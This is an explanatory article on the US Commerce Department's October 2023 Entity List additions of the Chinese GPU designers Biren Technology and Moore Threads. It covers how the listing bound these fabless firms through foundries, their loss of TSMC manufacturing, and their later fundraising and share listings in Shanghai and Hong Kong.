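# The October 2023 US Entity List additions of Biren Technology and Moore Threads

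## What did the United States do in October 2023, and how does it bind a company that has no factory?

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, added 13 Chinese entities to its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send foreign parties on this list any goods or technology covered by US export rules. Most of the 13 belong to two start-ups, Biren Technology of Shanghai and Moore Threads of Beijing. Both design graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel and are used for graphics and artificial intelligence (AI). Both are fabless, meaning their chips are made by a foundry, a factory that produces other companies' designs for a fee. On the same day BIS announced revised controls on exports of AI chips to China in general. These controls are legally separate from the listing and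 affect the two companies in a different way.

Wen Zhang founded Biren in September 2019. According to Biren Technology's *全球發售* (2025), the Chinese-language prospectus for its Hong Kong share sale, the company has developed two chips, the BR106 and the BR110. It launched its first products in August 2022 and began earning revenue from them in 2023. Zhang Jianzhong, previously a global vice president of Nvidia and head of its China business, founded Moore Threads in 2020. The trade site Laoyaoba dates the founding to June, but Li, one of its reporters, dates it to October. Moore Threads finished its first GPU in November 2021 and launched it as Sudi in March 2022.

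### The rule of 17 October

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury also have seats. The committee adds an entry by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove or modify one, so a single department can keep a company on the list. To add a company, the committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that the company has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Additions* (2023), the rule that listed the 13, sets out this procedure.

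BIS's rule took effect on 17 October 2023, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from requirements for public notice, comment and a delay before taking effect.

BIS said it added all 13 entities because they are involved in developing advanced computing chips, which can supply AI capabilities for weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. The rule mentions no military customer, diverted shipment or breach of earlier controls by either company. Because the stated reason is the kind of chip they develop and how others could use it, it is hard to see how either company could remove that reason without leaving its main business.

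The terms are identical for every entry. Anyone who wants to send a listed company an item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US export-control rules, must apply for a licence. The requirement covers all such items, including ordinary American office computers as well as chip-design software. BIS reviews each application under a presumption of denial, meaning that it will refuse unless the applicant shows good reason to grant the licence. Each entry also carries a footnote 4 designation, which extends the requirement to certain goods made outside the United States.

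A savings clause allowed items already aboard a carrier on 17 October under an actual order to continue to their destination without a new licence, provided they arrived before 16 November. It did not cover goods that had not left by midnight, including wafers still in production.

BIS had made a larger set of additions earlier in the month. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2023), effective 6 October, added 49 entities under 52 entries, of which 42 were Chinese. Biren and Moore Threads were added only by the later rule. The two rules together made 55 Chinese additions in October.

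### Thirteen entries and two companies

Seven of the 13 entries include Biren's name, and three include Moore Threads', which BIS spells "Moore Thread". The other three include neither: Light Cloud (Hangzhou) Technology, Superburning Semiconductor (Nanjing) and Suzhou Xinyan Holdings. BIS did not say who owns them.

Biren's prospectus names eight companies in its group that are on the Entity List, including Shanghai Xinzhili Enterprise Development, formerly Suzhou Xinyan Holdings. BIS's original entry for Suzhou Xinyan also gives Shanghai Xinzhili as an alias. *US expands curbs to stop China's chiplet advancement and some DUV acquisition* (Hsiao, 2023) matched the entry to a Suzhou semiconductor company with a similar-sounding Chinese name, apparently because the English name was converted back into Chinese incorrectly.

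| Owner | Entries in the rule |
|---|---|
| Biren (8) | Beijing Biren Technology Development; Guangzhou Biren Integrated Circuit; Hangzhou Biren Technology Development; Shanghai Biren Information Technology; Shanghai Biren Integrated Circuit; Shanghai Biren Intelligent Technology; Zhuhai Biren Integrated Circuit; Suzhou Xinyan Holdings |
| Moore Threads (3) | Moore Thread Intelligent Technology in Beijing, Chengdu and Shanghai |
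| Not established (2) | Light Cloud (Hangzhou) Technology; Superburning Semiconductor (Nanjing) |

Light Cloud and Superburning are not among the eight, so they were probably not Biren subsidiaries when the prospectus came out in December 2025. Their absence does not show that they belong to Moore Threads, and their ownership remains unclear.

This uncertainty explains why accounts of the listing differ slightly. The law firm Thompson Hine (2023) described the additions as two Chinese entities and their subsidiaries, 13 in all, and another firm, Hughes Hubbard (2023), gave a similar description. Hsiao wrote more cautiously that the 13 were "mostly subsidiaries" of the two. Some accounts count two and others 13 because the licence requirement applies to each named legal entity, while investors and journalists think in terms of corporate groups. The difference has practical consequences because,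 until September 2025, the listing did not cover subsidiaries that BIS had not named.

### One order for wafers

Suppose that Shanghai Biren Intelligent Technology, the group's parent company, orders a batch of wafers from a foundry in Taiwan. (A wafer is a silicon disc on which a foundry makes many chips.) The design is Chinese, and the finished wafers will fly to Shanghai without passing through the United States. US export law ordinarily covers goods that are in the United States, goods of US origin, and foreign goods that contain enough controlled US content. These wafers may not fall into any of these categories.

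Footnote 4 closes that gap by applying one version of the foreign direct product rule, which brings foreign-made goods under the EAR when their makers use certain US technology, software or equipment. This version, in section 734.9(e)(2) of the regulations, has two parts, and an item must meet both.

The first part concerns how the foundry made the wafers. Wafers qualify if they are the direct product of specified US technology or software, chiefly for semiconductors, computing and telecommunications. They also qualify if the plant that made them, or a major component of that plant, is itself a direct product of such technology or software. Advanced foundries in Taiwan depend on American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. A single essential machine of that kind is enough for the wafers to meet the first part, regardless of Biren's chip design.

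The second part concerns who is involved. The wafers meet it if the exporter knows that a footnote 4 company is a party to the transaction, whether as purchaser, intermediate consignee, ultimate consignee or end user. They also meet it if the exporter knows that they will go into, or help to produce or develop, something that such a company makes, buys or orders. Shanghai Biren's name is on the purchase order, so the wafers clearly meet this part.

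Because both parts are met, the wafers are subject to the EAR even though no American has handled them. The foundry must get a licence from BIS before it ships them, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Hughes Hubbard reached the same conclusion the day after the announcement and added that the requirement also covers chips sent to parties acting on a listed company's behalf.

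The obligation therefore falls on the supplier. Biren has no plant that US officials could inspect or cut off from equipment, but a foundry does, and it would lose far more by breaking US law than by refusing one start-up's orders. This is how a listing can tightly bind a fabless company. Both companies lost the services of TSMC, the largest Taiwanese foundry. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Comprehensive Upgrade of Its Controls on Semiconductor Exports to China* (2023), a law firm's memorandum from two weeks after the listing, called footnote 4 "perhaps more damaging" than the basic licence requirement. It predicted that the two companies would run into obstacles with overseas tape-out, when a designer hands a finished design to a foundry for its first manufacture.

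The foundry still needs a licence if it knows that a trading company buying the wafers will resell them to Shanghai Biren. It also needs one if Shanghai Biren buys the wafers for somebody else because, as Biren Technology told investors, the restrictions apply whenever a listed company is the buyer or otherwise takes part, even if it is not the intended end user.

Moving the order to a foundry in mainland China does not necessarily remove the licence requirement, which covers transfers within a country as well as exports. A mainland foundry that uses American machines could produce wafers that meet the same two-part test. In practice, US officials can see much less of such a transaction and have less power over the parties. Biren states in the prospectus that it does not currently buy or use items under US export control. Its US export-control lawyers, Jacobson Burton Kelley, concluded that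 its operations, including its instructions to foundries to make its chips, comply with US law.

The rule for design tools is simpler. Chip designers use specialised software to lay out and check a circuit before it is made, and selling American software of this kind to a listed company is an ordinary export that needs a licence. According to the prospectus, a listed company may keep using an item it acquired before 17 October 2023, but may not obtain further copies or updated versions. Its design team can keep working with old tools for a time, but the restriction puts it at a greater disadvantage as its competitors' tools improve.

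### What the listing adds to the chip rule

The chip rule that BIS announced the same day restricts chips by their performance, not by naming buyers. Under the October 2022 version, a chip needed a licence for China only if both its processing performance and its interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, passed set limits. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had reduced bandwidth but full processing performance. From 17 November 2023 BIS dropped the bandwidth test and relied on total processing performance. It also added a measure of performance density, which relates performance to chip area, so that buyers could not get round the limit by combining many smaller chips.

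The main calculation is simple:

Total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

A chip that reaches 4,800 is controlled whatever its density. If a chip has different speeds at different bit lengths, the highest result counts.

Biren published a peak speed of 1,024 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers for the BR100, the large AI processor it presented in August 2022. That gives 1,024 × 16 = 16,384, about 3.4 times the threshold. Its published speed on 8-bit numbers, 2,048 trillion operations per second, gives the same product. Moore Threads published 14.4 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers for the MTT S80, a graphics card for gamers. That gives 14.4 × 32 = 460.8, just under a tenth of the threshold and well below 1,600, the level at which density starts to matter.

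The chip rule alone would stop a foreign foundry from shipping BR100s to China without a licence, whoever had ordered them, so for that chip the listing mostly duplicates an existing restriction. The listing matters more for the S80. Any unlisted Chinese company could order a chip of that class from Taiwan because it falls well below the performance limits, but Moore Threads would need a licence. Section 734.9(e)(2) contains no performance threshold, so if a listed company places the order, a chip for a cheap display card needs a licence just as a data-centre processor does.

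The listing also cuts off routes that the chip rule left open. BIS exempted some chips for consumer products and created a licence exception for chips just under the main limits, under which an exporter notifies the agency and gets an answer within 25 days. A company on the Entity List loses most licence exceptions. The listing took effect immediately, a month before the chip rule.

The two measures had opposite commercial effects on Biren and Moore Threads. The chip rule weakened Nvidia, their strongest foreign competitor in the Chinese market, by blocking its A800 and H800. The listing, made the same day, made it harder for the two companies to produce replacements. Anyone who later credits or blames "the October 2023 controls" for the companies' results therefore needs to specify which measure they mean.

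### Replies, and the position since

In a letter that Li reported soon afterwards, Zhang Jianzhong of Moore Threads pointed to the three GPUs the company had completed by its third anniversary. He acknowledged "many challenges" and a long road ahead, but wrote that nothing would affect the company's determination to continue. Hsiao reported that the Chinese embassy told Reuters the new restrictions were arbitrary, politically driven, and contrary to market principles and fair competition. According to its prospectus, Biren revised its trade compliance programme in December 2023 to deal with the US controls.

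The entries remained in force after the administration that made them left office. In April 2024 BIS amended the entry for Biren's parent company to add another alias, "Shanghai Biren Technology", and the December 2025 prospectus treats all eight Biren listings as in force. Prospector Labs' *FEOC Compliance Certificate* (2026), a commercial screening document that draws on federal lists, still flagged Shanghai Biren Integrated Circuit on 21 June 2026. An undated Prospector Labs record shows the main Moore Threads entry with its original terms. These sources are weaker evidence than the government's own list and do not establish whether the entries are still in force in December 2026, but any removal after June would have required the committee's unanimous vote.

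For a few weeks from 29 September 2025, a BIS rule usually called the affiliates rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which one or more listed parties held at least 50 per cent, directly or indirectly. Before that, according to Biren's lawyers, the listing did not apply to legally separate companies in the group that BIS had not named. One of these is Shanghai Aoyan Technology, a wholly owned subsidiary that Biren set up on 7 November 2023, three weeks after the listing. Biren counted four unlisted companies in its group that the new rule would cover. It told investors that the effect would be immaterial because its unlisted companies neither bought nor planned to buy items subject to the EAR.

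The White House announced on 1 November 2025 that it would suspend the affiliates rule for a year as part of a trade deal with China. The suspension began on 10 November, and that year has now ended. It is unclear whether the rule is back in force or the US has extended the suspension. Foreign suppliers may treat Biren's four unlisted companies as ordinary Chinese customers only if the suspension is still in effect.

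## What happened to the manufacture of their chips?

TSMC reportedly stopped making Biren's chips a year before the 2023 listing, because of a different rule. The listing mattered mainly because it blocked the ways Biren could have resumed production. Press accounts usually attribute the loss of manufacturing to the listing itself. The Standard's *China AI chip firm Biren to launch Hong Kong IPO*, for example, reported that the listing prevented Biren from using TSMC to make its chips, which does not fit the dates well. The usual account is more plausible for Moore Threads, though the evidence is thinner.

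### Biren and TSMC before the listing

TSMC made the BR100 on its 7-nanometre process and packaged it with CoWoS, which mounts dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) side by side on a common base, according to Jon Peddie Research's *China’s Biren to feel the heat of US sanctions*. The BR100 contains two identical dies, and the smaller BR104 contains one. SemiAnalysis judged at the time, in *How China’s Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions*, that no plant in China could yet make such an advanced AI chip, although several Chinese companies could do comparable packaging.

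On 7 October 2022, BIS announced its first AI chip rule, which set limits on performance and on bandwidth (600 gigabytes a second). On 21 October, Bloomberg reported that Biren had concluded that its chips fell outside the rule. Days later, Bloomberg's *TSMC Suspends Work for Chinese Chip Startup Amid US Curbs* (2022) reported that TSMC had suspended production of Biren's advanced chips anyway. TSMC had not decided whether the chips crossed the threshold, but had stopped for the time being because public information suggested that they outperformed Nvidia's A100, which the new rule kept out of China.

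All of this came from one unnamed person, and TSMC said only that it complied with the relevant rules. The South China Morning Post, eeNews Europe's *Chip war sees TSMC stop work on Chinese AI chip* and Jon Peddie Research carried the same report, so they don't independently confirm it. Somewhat better support came in November, when six people told the Financial Times that Alibaba and Biren were redesigning chips to get under the limits. Biren would have had little reason to slow its best chip if TSMC had still been shipping the original. TechNode's *Alibaba and Biren slow chip performance to bypass US sanctions* (2022), which summarised the Financial Times report, added that Biren hoped TSMC could produce the new version.

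The change itself was small. The BR100 originally had eight of Biren's own BLink connections to other chips, each carrying 64 gigabytes a second, and a further 128 gigabytes a second over a standard connection called CXL. Biren removed one BLink from the specification:

Original: 8 × 64 + 128 = 640 gigabytes a second

Revised: 7 × 64 + 128 = 576 gigabytes a second

The revised figure is under 600 gigabytes a second, but it counts only traffic that leaves the package. Each die also exchanges 896 gigabytes a second with its neighbour. SemiAnalysis pointed out that the rule was unclear about whether the limit applied to a die or to a finished package. It also doubted that US officials could check whether Biren had disabled the eighth link. A senior Biren engineer told the Financial Times that "there are several ways" to calculate the transfer rate. The ambiguity helped Biren's case, but it also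 gave TSMC a good reason to wait, because a foundry that chose the wrong method would itself be breaking US law.

The BR104 posed a similar problem. Its external connections total 384 gigabytes a second, far below the limit, but it uses the same die as the BR100. SemiAnalysis argued that Chinese packaging companies could take BR104s apart and rebuild the dies into BR100s. If so, TSMC could not safely supply even the smaller product. It is unclear whether TSMC ever made the revised BR100, or delivered anything to Biren between the suspension and the listing.

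### What the listing changed for Biren

Until October 2023, TSMC's difficulty in making Biren's chips was their speed, which Biren could try to address by changing the design. After the listing, a slower design no longer helped, because footnote 4 applies to Biren as a customer regardless of the chip's speed.

The redesign would have failed under the revised chip rule anyway, because the rule dropped the bandwidth limit and the BR100 was far above the performance threshold. The BR104, which has half the BR100's computing power, was also far above it, with a score of 1,024 × 8 = 8,192.

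For these two chips, the listing only brought the licence requirement forward by a month. Its lasting effect was on Biren's future products, because the company could no longer design a weaker chip to fit under the new limits and have TSMC make it without a licence. Moving to another foundry would not restore Biren's access to new American design software.

### What Moore Threads lost

Moore Threads' break with TSMC is harder to date. Its MTT S80 graphics card was too slow for the October 2022 rule to give a foundry reason to refuse it, so if a foreign foundry stopped making that chip, the listing is the most likely cause. Press accounts treat TSMC as the company's foundry before October 2023. Moore Threads had completed three GPUs by then, but it is unclear which of them TSMC made.

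Moore Threads' own account of the damage is brief and mentions no foundry. It appears in CITIC Securities' *发行保荐书* (2025), the letter in which the bank sponsoring the company's Shanghai share sale recommended it to regulators and set out its risks. According to CITIC, the company's addition to the Entity List placed "certain restrictions" on buying materials produced in the United States, and on buying or using intellectual property and development tools that contain US technology. (In chip design, intellectual property usually means ready-made circuit blocks that a designer licenses.) Moore Threads had adjusted its supply chain in response, but CITIC warned that changing suppliers might bring extra costs because the industry is so specialised, and that revenue could in an extreme case fall sharply if the United States or other countries tightened their restrictions further.

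CITIC was recommending the shares, so it had reason to reassure investors, but it also undertook to compensate them for losses caused by false or misleading statements in its documents. The passage is therefore good evidence that the Entity List addition disrupted Moore Threads' supply. It gives no figure for the cost and does not name the suppliers that the company lost or found.

Moore Threads' audited accounts, *已审财务报表* (2025), contain some evidence of what happened to the manufacture of its chips. The balance-sheet figures in the table come from those accounts, and the purchasing shares come from CITIC's letter.

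| Moore Threads | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepayments at end of period (million yuan) | 47.5 | 76.1 | 567.1 | 1,134.9 |
| Inventories at end of period (million yuan) | 251.3 | 275.0 | 647.0 | 511.9 |
| Share of purchases from five largest suppliers | 58.0% | 48.0% | 62.6% | 52.7% |
| Share of purchases from related parties | 1.2% | 6.6% | 36.4% | 27.5% |

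At the end of 2023, Moore Threads' prepayments (money paid for goods or services not yet received) came to little more than a quarter of the value of its inventories. By mid-2025 they were more than twice that value. CITIC said they were mainly advance payments for materials, and that they rose partly because the business was growing quickly and needed more materials. It also said that "changes in the internal and external environment" meant Moore Threads had to order early and pay part of the price in advance, as was customary in the industry. The external changes may well include the company's addition to the Entity List, but CITIC did not mention it here.

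Most of the increase came after October 2023, as one would expect if Moore Threads had lost an established foundry and had to secure capacity from suppliers that did not know it well. But the company also had much more to spend. Its cash rose from 794.2 million yuan at the end of 2023 to 4,895.7 million a year later, and the 2023 balance would not have covered the prepayments of mid-2025. The totals do not separate wafers from memory or packaging, or show whether the new suppliers charged more.

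Moore Threads' accounts do not suggest that it built up a large stockpile of chips before the listing. Inventories rose by only 9 per cent during 2023, and cash payments for goods and services fell from 452.2 million yuan to 284.8 million. The company could have bought chips and sold them within the year, in which case they would not appear in year-end inventories. But a customer that expected to be cut off and had the money would probably have bought more.

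The sharp growth in purchases from related parties, meaning people or companies with ties of ownership or management to the buyer, is harder to interpret. It could have come from a move to a domestic manufacturer that had invested in Moore Threads, or from buying through an affiliated trading company that resells other firms' goods. CITIC treated dependence on these suppliers as a risk in itself, because Moore Threads might be unable to complete planned production if they failed to deliver and it could not replace them.

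### Biren's substitutes

Biren Technology gave investors a more confident account in its prospectus. It said that its companies on the Entity List had previously bought some items that were or might be subject to the EAR and were needed to develop and produce its products. It had signed agreements with domestic suppliers for these items or developed substitutes itself. Biren reported no material harm to product performance, commercial launches or research, and expected domestic suppliers to save it money and provide better local support. It also said that no investor or existing customer had withdrawn because of the listing.

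In the risk section of the same document, however, Biren acknowledged that worsening political relations, including sanctions and export controls, had already affected its operations and might continue to do so. It had not yet proved that it could manufacture on a large scale, and its manufacturing partners might lack the time or capacity to increase output if demand exceeded its forecasts. Both accounts can be true, since an effect can be real without being "material" to investors. Biren's reassurance also concerns the products it sells, not what it could have sold if TSMC had continued to make its chips.

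Caixin Global's *Cash-Hungry China AI Companies Turn to Hong Kong Listings* (2025) reported that Biren had three AI chips on sale, launched between 2023 and 2025, whereas Biren's prospectus lists two, the BR106 and BR110. The third is probably the BR166, which joins two BR106 dies in one package. Data passes between those dies at 896 gigabytes a second, the same rate SemiAnalysis gave for the BR100, so Biren may have reused much of its 2022 design, although one matching figure does not prove it.

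Products sold in 2023 could have contained chips that TSMC delivered before it stopped, because a listed company may keep using its existing stock. Old stock is a much less convincing explanation for 2025. According to Biren Technology's *2025 Annual Report*, Biren brought the BR106 and BR166 into volume production that year and delivered several computing clusters with thousands of cards each. Output on that scale, three years after the reported suspension, is the best evidence that Biren has found a working replacement for TSMC.

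Biren is also spending heavily to secure supplies. In the first half of 2025 its five largest suppliers accounted for 64.1 per cent of its purchases, and the largest for 34.9 per cent. Inventories stood at 948.6 million yuan at the end of 2025, which the company attributed to faster-growing demand and the need for a resilient supply chain. Six months later they had reached 1,214.8 million yuan, according to Biren's half-year results, *截至2026年6月30日止六個月中期業績公告* (2026). Prepayments for inventories and services more than tripled over the same six months, from 464.8 million yuan to 1,534.0 million. Biren said it had locked in enough capacity at key points in the supply chain to prepare for volume production of its next-generation chips.

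As with Moore Threads, the figures show that Biren must commit money early, but not why. The increase came more than two years after Biren was added to the Entity List and just before a major product launch, when any fabless company would be placing large orders.

### The timetable of the BR20X

Biren designed its next product, the BR20X series, for both training and running AI models. It will handle numbers in shorter eight-bit and four-bit formats, which allow more calculations for the same energy. In December 2025 Biren warned investors that its annual loss would grow, partly because it was spending more to bring the BR20X to tape-out. It planned to start selling the series in 2026, and Caixin Global reported that further launches would follow through 2028.

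Biren Technology repeated the 2026 target for its next-generation series in its annual report of March 2026. In its half-year results of 28 August, with four months left in the year, it said the series' release and production were on schedule but reported no sales and gave no launch date. A delay would be weak evidence of the listing's effect, because design problems often delay new chips.

### Who makes the chips now?

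Neither company names its replacement foundry. Biren told investors that it had turned to domestic suppliers, and its annual report gives "manufactured in China" as part of its mission. Both statements point to a foundry in mainland China. Moore Threads has disclosed only that it adjusted its supply chain.

The usual inference is that both companies went to SMIC, the largest mainland foundry. SMIC was the first on the mainland to produce chips of roughly the 7-nanometre class, such as the BR100, in volume, and few other foundries in China could make them. The inference is reasonable for the companies' most advanced products but weaker for simpler chips, which more foundries can make. Published accounts do not confirm it for either company.

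If the guess is right, the companies depend on scarce production capacity at SMIC. Export controls keep the newest lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern, out of China. SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes on older machines, which takes more machine time per wafer and creates more opportunities for defects. Defects mean more wafers are needed to fill an order. For example, if a wafer holds 100 chips, an order for 10,000 working chips takes 125 wafers when 80 chips on each wafer work, but 250 when only 40 do. The problem is worst for large AI chips, because a bigger die is more likely to contain a flaw.

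Huawei, a much larger customer with AI chips of its own, needs the same production lines. Competition for those lines probably increased in late 2024, because Chinese designers who lost access to TSMC had little choice but to look for manufacturers in China. DeepLearning.AI's *Further Chip Restrictions on China* reported that TSMC had told Alibaba, Baidu and others that it would stop making their most advanced chips from 13 November. TSMC had earlier cut off Sophgo, a Chinese designer that had used TSMC's plants to make a chip for Huawei, according to GZERO Media's *The US tells TSMC to cut off China*.

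A foundry with more orders than it can fill can ask small customers to pay early, which would help explain the prepayments at both companies. For about a year, the listing denied Biren and Moore Threads access to TSMC, which some unlisted Chinese competitors could still use. The November 2024 cut-off then stopped many of those competitors from using TSMC for their most advanced chips too. The two start-ups had the advantage of having started looking for a replacement earlier, but they now had to share whatever capacity they had found with much richer companies.

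## How did they raise money and go public while listed?

The Entity List restricts what suppliers may send a company but does not stop investors from buying its shares. Biren and Moore Threads have raised a little over US$3 billion in public share sales since BIS added them to the list, all of it since December 2025. Other US rules do restrict investment, and one of them refers to the Entity List.

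### US rules on investment

The Treasury's outbound investment rule, which took effect on 2 January 2025, covers US investors in Chinese companies working on certain chips, quantum technologies or AI systems. An investor in an ordinary Chinese chip designer only has to notify the Treasury. The rule forbids investment in companies that design chips above the main performance limits in BIS's chip rule. It also forbids investment in any company in the covered fields that is on the Entity List, regardless of its chips' performance.

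The ban on US investment would cover a designer of chips like Biren's BR100 even if the company were not on the Entity List. If a company's best chip was the one in Moore Threads' S80 graphics card, a US venture fund could invest after filing a notice, unless the company was listed. No such ban applied between October 2023 and the end of 2024, although investors knew from an August 2023 executive order that one was coming.

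The rule exempts shares that already trade on a stock exchange in any country, as long as the buyer gets only the usual rights of a small shareholder. A US fund can therefore buy Biren's shares in Hong Kong. It is less clear whether the exemption covers shares sold in the offering itself, before trading starts. Under its prospectus, Biren offered those shares only outside the United States, which excluded many American institutions anyway.

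Congress has since written the programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the defence bill signed in December 2025. The act gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations. The 2025 rule applies until those take effect.

The US Treasury keeps a separate list of companies it links to China's military-industrial complex, and US investors may not buy their publicly traded shares. That makes it much harsher than the Entity List on companies that have gone public. SMIC is on the Treasury list, but Biren and Moore Threads do not appear to be. SenseTime, an AI company where Biren's founder had been president, was about to go public in Hong Kong when the Treasury added it in December 2021. SenseTime postponed the share sale and relaunched it without US investors.

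### Private money after October 2023

Moore Threads was short of cash when BIS listed it. Its cash at the end of 2023 would have covered only about seven months of research and development spending at that year's rate. Press reports in November 2023 linked the founder's letter to staff with job cuts, though it is unclear how many people left. In the letter, as Li reported it, the founder insisted that "there is no darkest moment for Chinese GPUs". Despite the cuts, research and development spending rose slightly in 2024, from 1,334 million yuan to 1,359 million.

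Money from investors kept Moore Threads in business. TechNode reported that by November 2024 the company had raised more than 5 billion yuan in six rounds, and that one ranking of start-ups valued it at 25.5 billion yuan. Its backers included Sequoia China, ByteDance, Tencent and an investment arm of the state-owned operator China Mobile. The reported total does not show how much Moore Threads raised after it was added to the Entity List, but its cash grew by about 4.1 billion yuan in 2024 even though it lost 1.6 billion that year. Nearly all of that increase must have come from investors or lenders.

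According to the shareholder register in Moore Threads' *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2025), the announcement of its Shanghai listing, investors under a 36-month ban on selling held at least 11.5 per cent of the company before the offering. Chinese rules impose this longer ban, which runs from the date of purchase, on investors who bought in during the year before a company applied to go public. The Moore Threads investors therefore bought after mid-2024, when the company had been on the Entity List for more than eight months.

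Biren moved more slowly toward a listing. Press reports in the summer of 2023 said it was considering listing in Hong Kong that year, but it did not. It is unclear whether the Entity List, the earlier loss of TSMC or something else stopped it. According to Reuters' *China AI chip firm Biren raises new funds, plans Hong Kong IPO* (2025), the company filed documents for a mainland listing in 2024, then turned back to Hong Kong. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that it did so partly because mainland regulators were less tolerant of loss-making companies.

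The same report said Biren had just raised about 1.5 billion yuan, mainly from state-linked investors. One source said these included a state-backed fund from Guangdong province and another from the Shanghai government. Two sources put Biren's value before the round at about 14 billion yuan. By then some senior executives had left, including the co-founder Xu Lingjie. The report does not say whether the state funds invested because private investors had refused.

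### Moore Threads in Shanghai

Mainland China loosened its listing rules just as Biren was turning away from a listing there. On 18 June 2025 the China Securities Regulatory Commission announced reforms to the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, including a new tier for companies that are not yet profitable. The exchange accepted Moore Threads' application on 30 June and cleared it 88 days later, on 26 September. The commission approved the application on 30 October. *Sci-Tech Innovation Accelerates Again* (Niu, 2025) reported that market observers credited the reforms with speeding up reviews.

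Moore Threads sold 70 million new shares at 114.28 yuan each, raising 8.0 billion yuan before costs. It planned to spend the money on a new AI chip for training and running models, a new graphics chip, and an AI "system on a chip", which combines several kinds of processor. The rest would go to working capital. The official name of each chip project includes a phrase meaning "independent and controllable", the usual Chinese term for technology that foreign governments cannot cut off.

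Moore Threads told investors about its addition to the Entity List. Its stock listing announcement puts the addition third among 14 special risks, after the company's losses and possible removal from the exchange, and repeats the warning about supplies that CITIC had given regulators. The company expected to make a profit in 2027 at the earliest, and its founder promised to keep his shares for longer if it failed to do so.

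The offer price valued Moore Threads at 53.7 billion yuan, about twice the 2024 estimate and 122.5 times its 2024 revenue. The company compared itself with six listed chip firms valued at an average of 111 times revenue. Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer, raised that average with a multiple of 478, while the other five had multiples of 82 or less.

Small investors applied for 4,126 times as many Moore Threads shares as were available to them, according to Particle.news' *Moore Threads’ $1.1 Billion STAR Market IPO Draws 4,126x Retail Demand*. The company had also reserved a fifth of the offering for strategic investors, who agreed to hold their shares for at least a year. Apart from its own staff and a subsidiary of CITIC Securities, there were eight strategic investors, which together put in about 1.1 billion yuan. Most of the eight were arms of state-owned groups, local governments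 or national funds, such as China Telecom's investment company and a fund for restructuring state enterprises. The clearest exception was a company in the Meituan food-delivery group.

Moore Threads began trading on 5 December 2025. Its shares closed that day at 600.50 yuan, 425 per cent above the offer price, according to Yicai Global's *Moore Threads Falls by Limit After Chinese GPU Maker’s First Share Unlock*. (The Standard gives 605 yuan.) They reached 941.08 yuan on the fifth day. Both prices are weaker evidence of the company's value than they seem, because only 6.25 per cent of its shares were free to trade at first, so a modest number of buyers could raise the price a lot. The exchange's 20 per cent limit on daily movements also does not apply during a new stock's first five days.

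Moore Threads' share price fell as more shares came onto the market. On 7 September 2026, another 5.5 per cent of the company became tradable and the shares fell by the daily limit of 20 per cent, to 415.48 yuan. A further 185.9 million shares, or 39.55 per cent of the company, become tradable on 7 December 2026. This will raise the tradable portion from 11.73 per cent to 51.29 per cent, according to Caixin's *摩尔线程近四成股本迎解禁* (2026). In November the company announced that it would spend between 500 million and 1 billion yuan buying back shares for its staff, at no more than 511 yuan each.

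Several state-linked shareholders have said they will hold on to their shares. National Business Daily's *摩尔线程近四成股份明日解禁* (2026) quotes a China Mobile fund as having no plans to sell for now. Others, including funds linked to China Merchants and China Telecom, promised that any future sales would be orderly. These statements are not binding, but a private fund that needs to return money to its own investors would find it harder to make them.

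### The plan for a second listing

On 9 August 2026 Moore Threads announced that it would also seek a Hong Kong listing by issuing H shares, the shares of mainland companies that trade there. It said it wanted to expand internationally, attract research and management staff worldwide and improve its governance, according to 苗 (2026), in *科创板上市八个月后 摩尔线程筹划赴香港IPO*. The company would have 24 months from its shareholders' approval to complete the sale. Caixin Global's *Moore Threads Plans Hong Kong Listing to Fuel AI Chip Push* (2026) attributed the plan to Chinese chip designers' need for a great deal of capital to compete for supplies while US export controls tighten.

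In September The Standard, citing the International Financing Review, reported that Moore Threads had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing and could raise at least US$1 billion for research, sales, acquisitions and working capital. By early December there was still no public sign of an offering. The company's Shanghai share price matters to an offering because investors in Hong Kong usually expect to pay less than the mainland price for the same company.

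### Biren in Hong Kong

Biren went public in Hong Kong on 2 January 2026 under Chapter 18C, the exchange's rules for technology companies with little revenue or profit. It sold shares at HK$19.60, the top of its range. They closed the first day at HK$34.46, up 76 per cent, the best debut since early 2021 among Hong Kong listings that raised at least US$700 million. Cha and Li (2026) reported in *AI chip designer Biren’s shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong* that small investors applied for more than 2,300 times the shares set aside for them and that the company raised US$717 million.

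That sum is larger than the number of shares first offered would suggest:

247,692,800 shares × HK$19.60 = HK$4,854.8 million, or about US$624 million

With 15 per cent more shares: HK$4,854.8 million × 1.15 = HK$5,583.0 million, or about US$717 million

Biren reported the second figure as its gross proceeds. The prospectus gave Biren two ways to sell extra shares. An offer size adjustment option let it enlarge the sale before trading began. An over-allotment option lets the banks handling a sale take extra shares, usually in the weeks after trading starts. Fangda Partners, Biren's Chinese lawyers, described HK$5.58 billion as the total if the banks used the over-allotment option in full. But newspapers were already reporting that sum on the first day of trading, which suggests the extra shares came from the adjustment option.

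Biren set aside about 85 per cent of the net proceeds for research and development, 5 per cent for marketing and sales, and 10 per cent for working capital. In the prospectus, it discussed the Entity List at length but played down its effects.

Biren sold shares twice more within ten months, both times through placements, in which a listed company sells new shares directly to a small group of professional investors. Its shareholders had authorised the board in June to issue up to 20 per cent more shares, so neither sale needed another vote.

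| Public share sale | Shares (million) | Price per share | Raised before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads, Shanghai, December 2025 | 70.0 | 114.28 yuan | 8.00 billion yuan |
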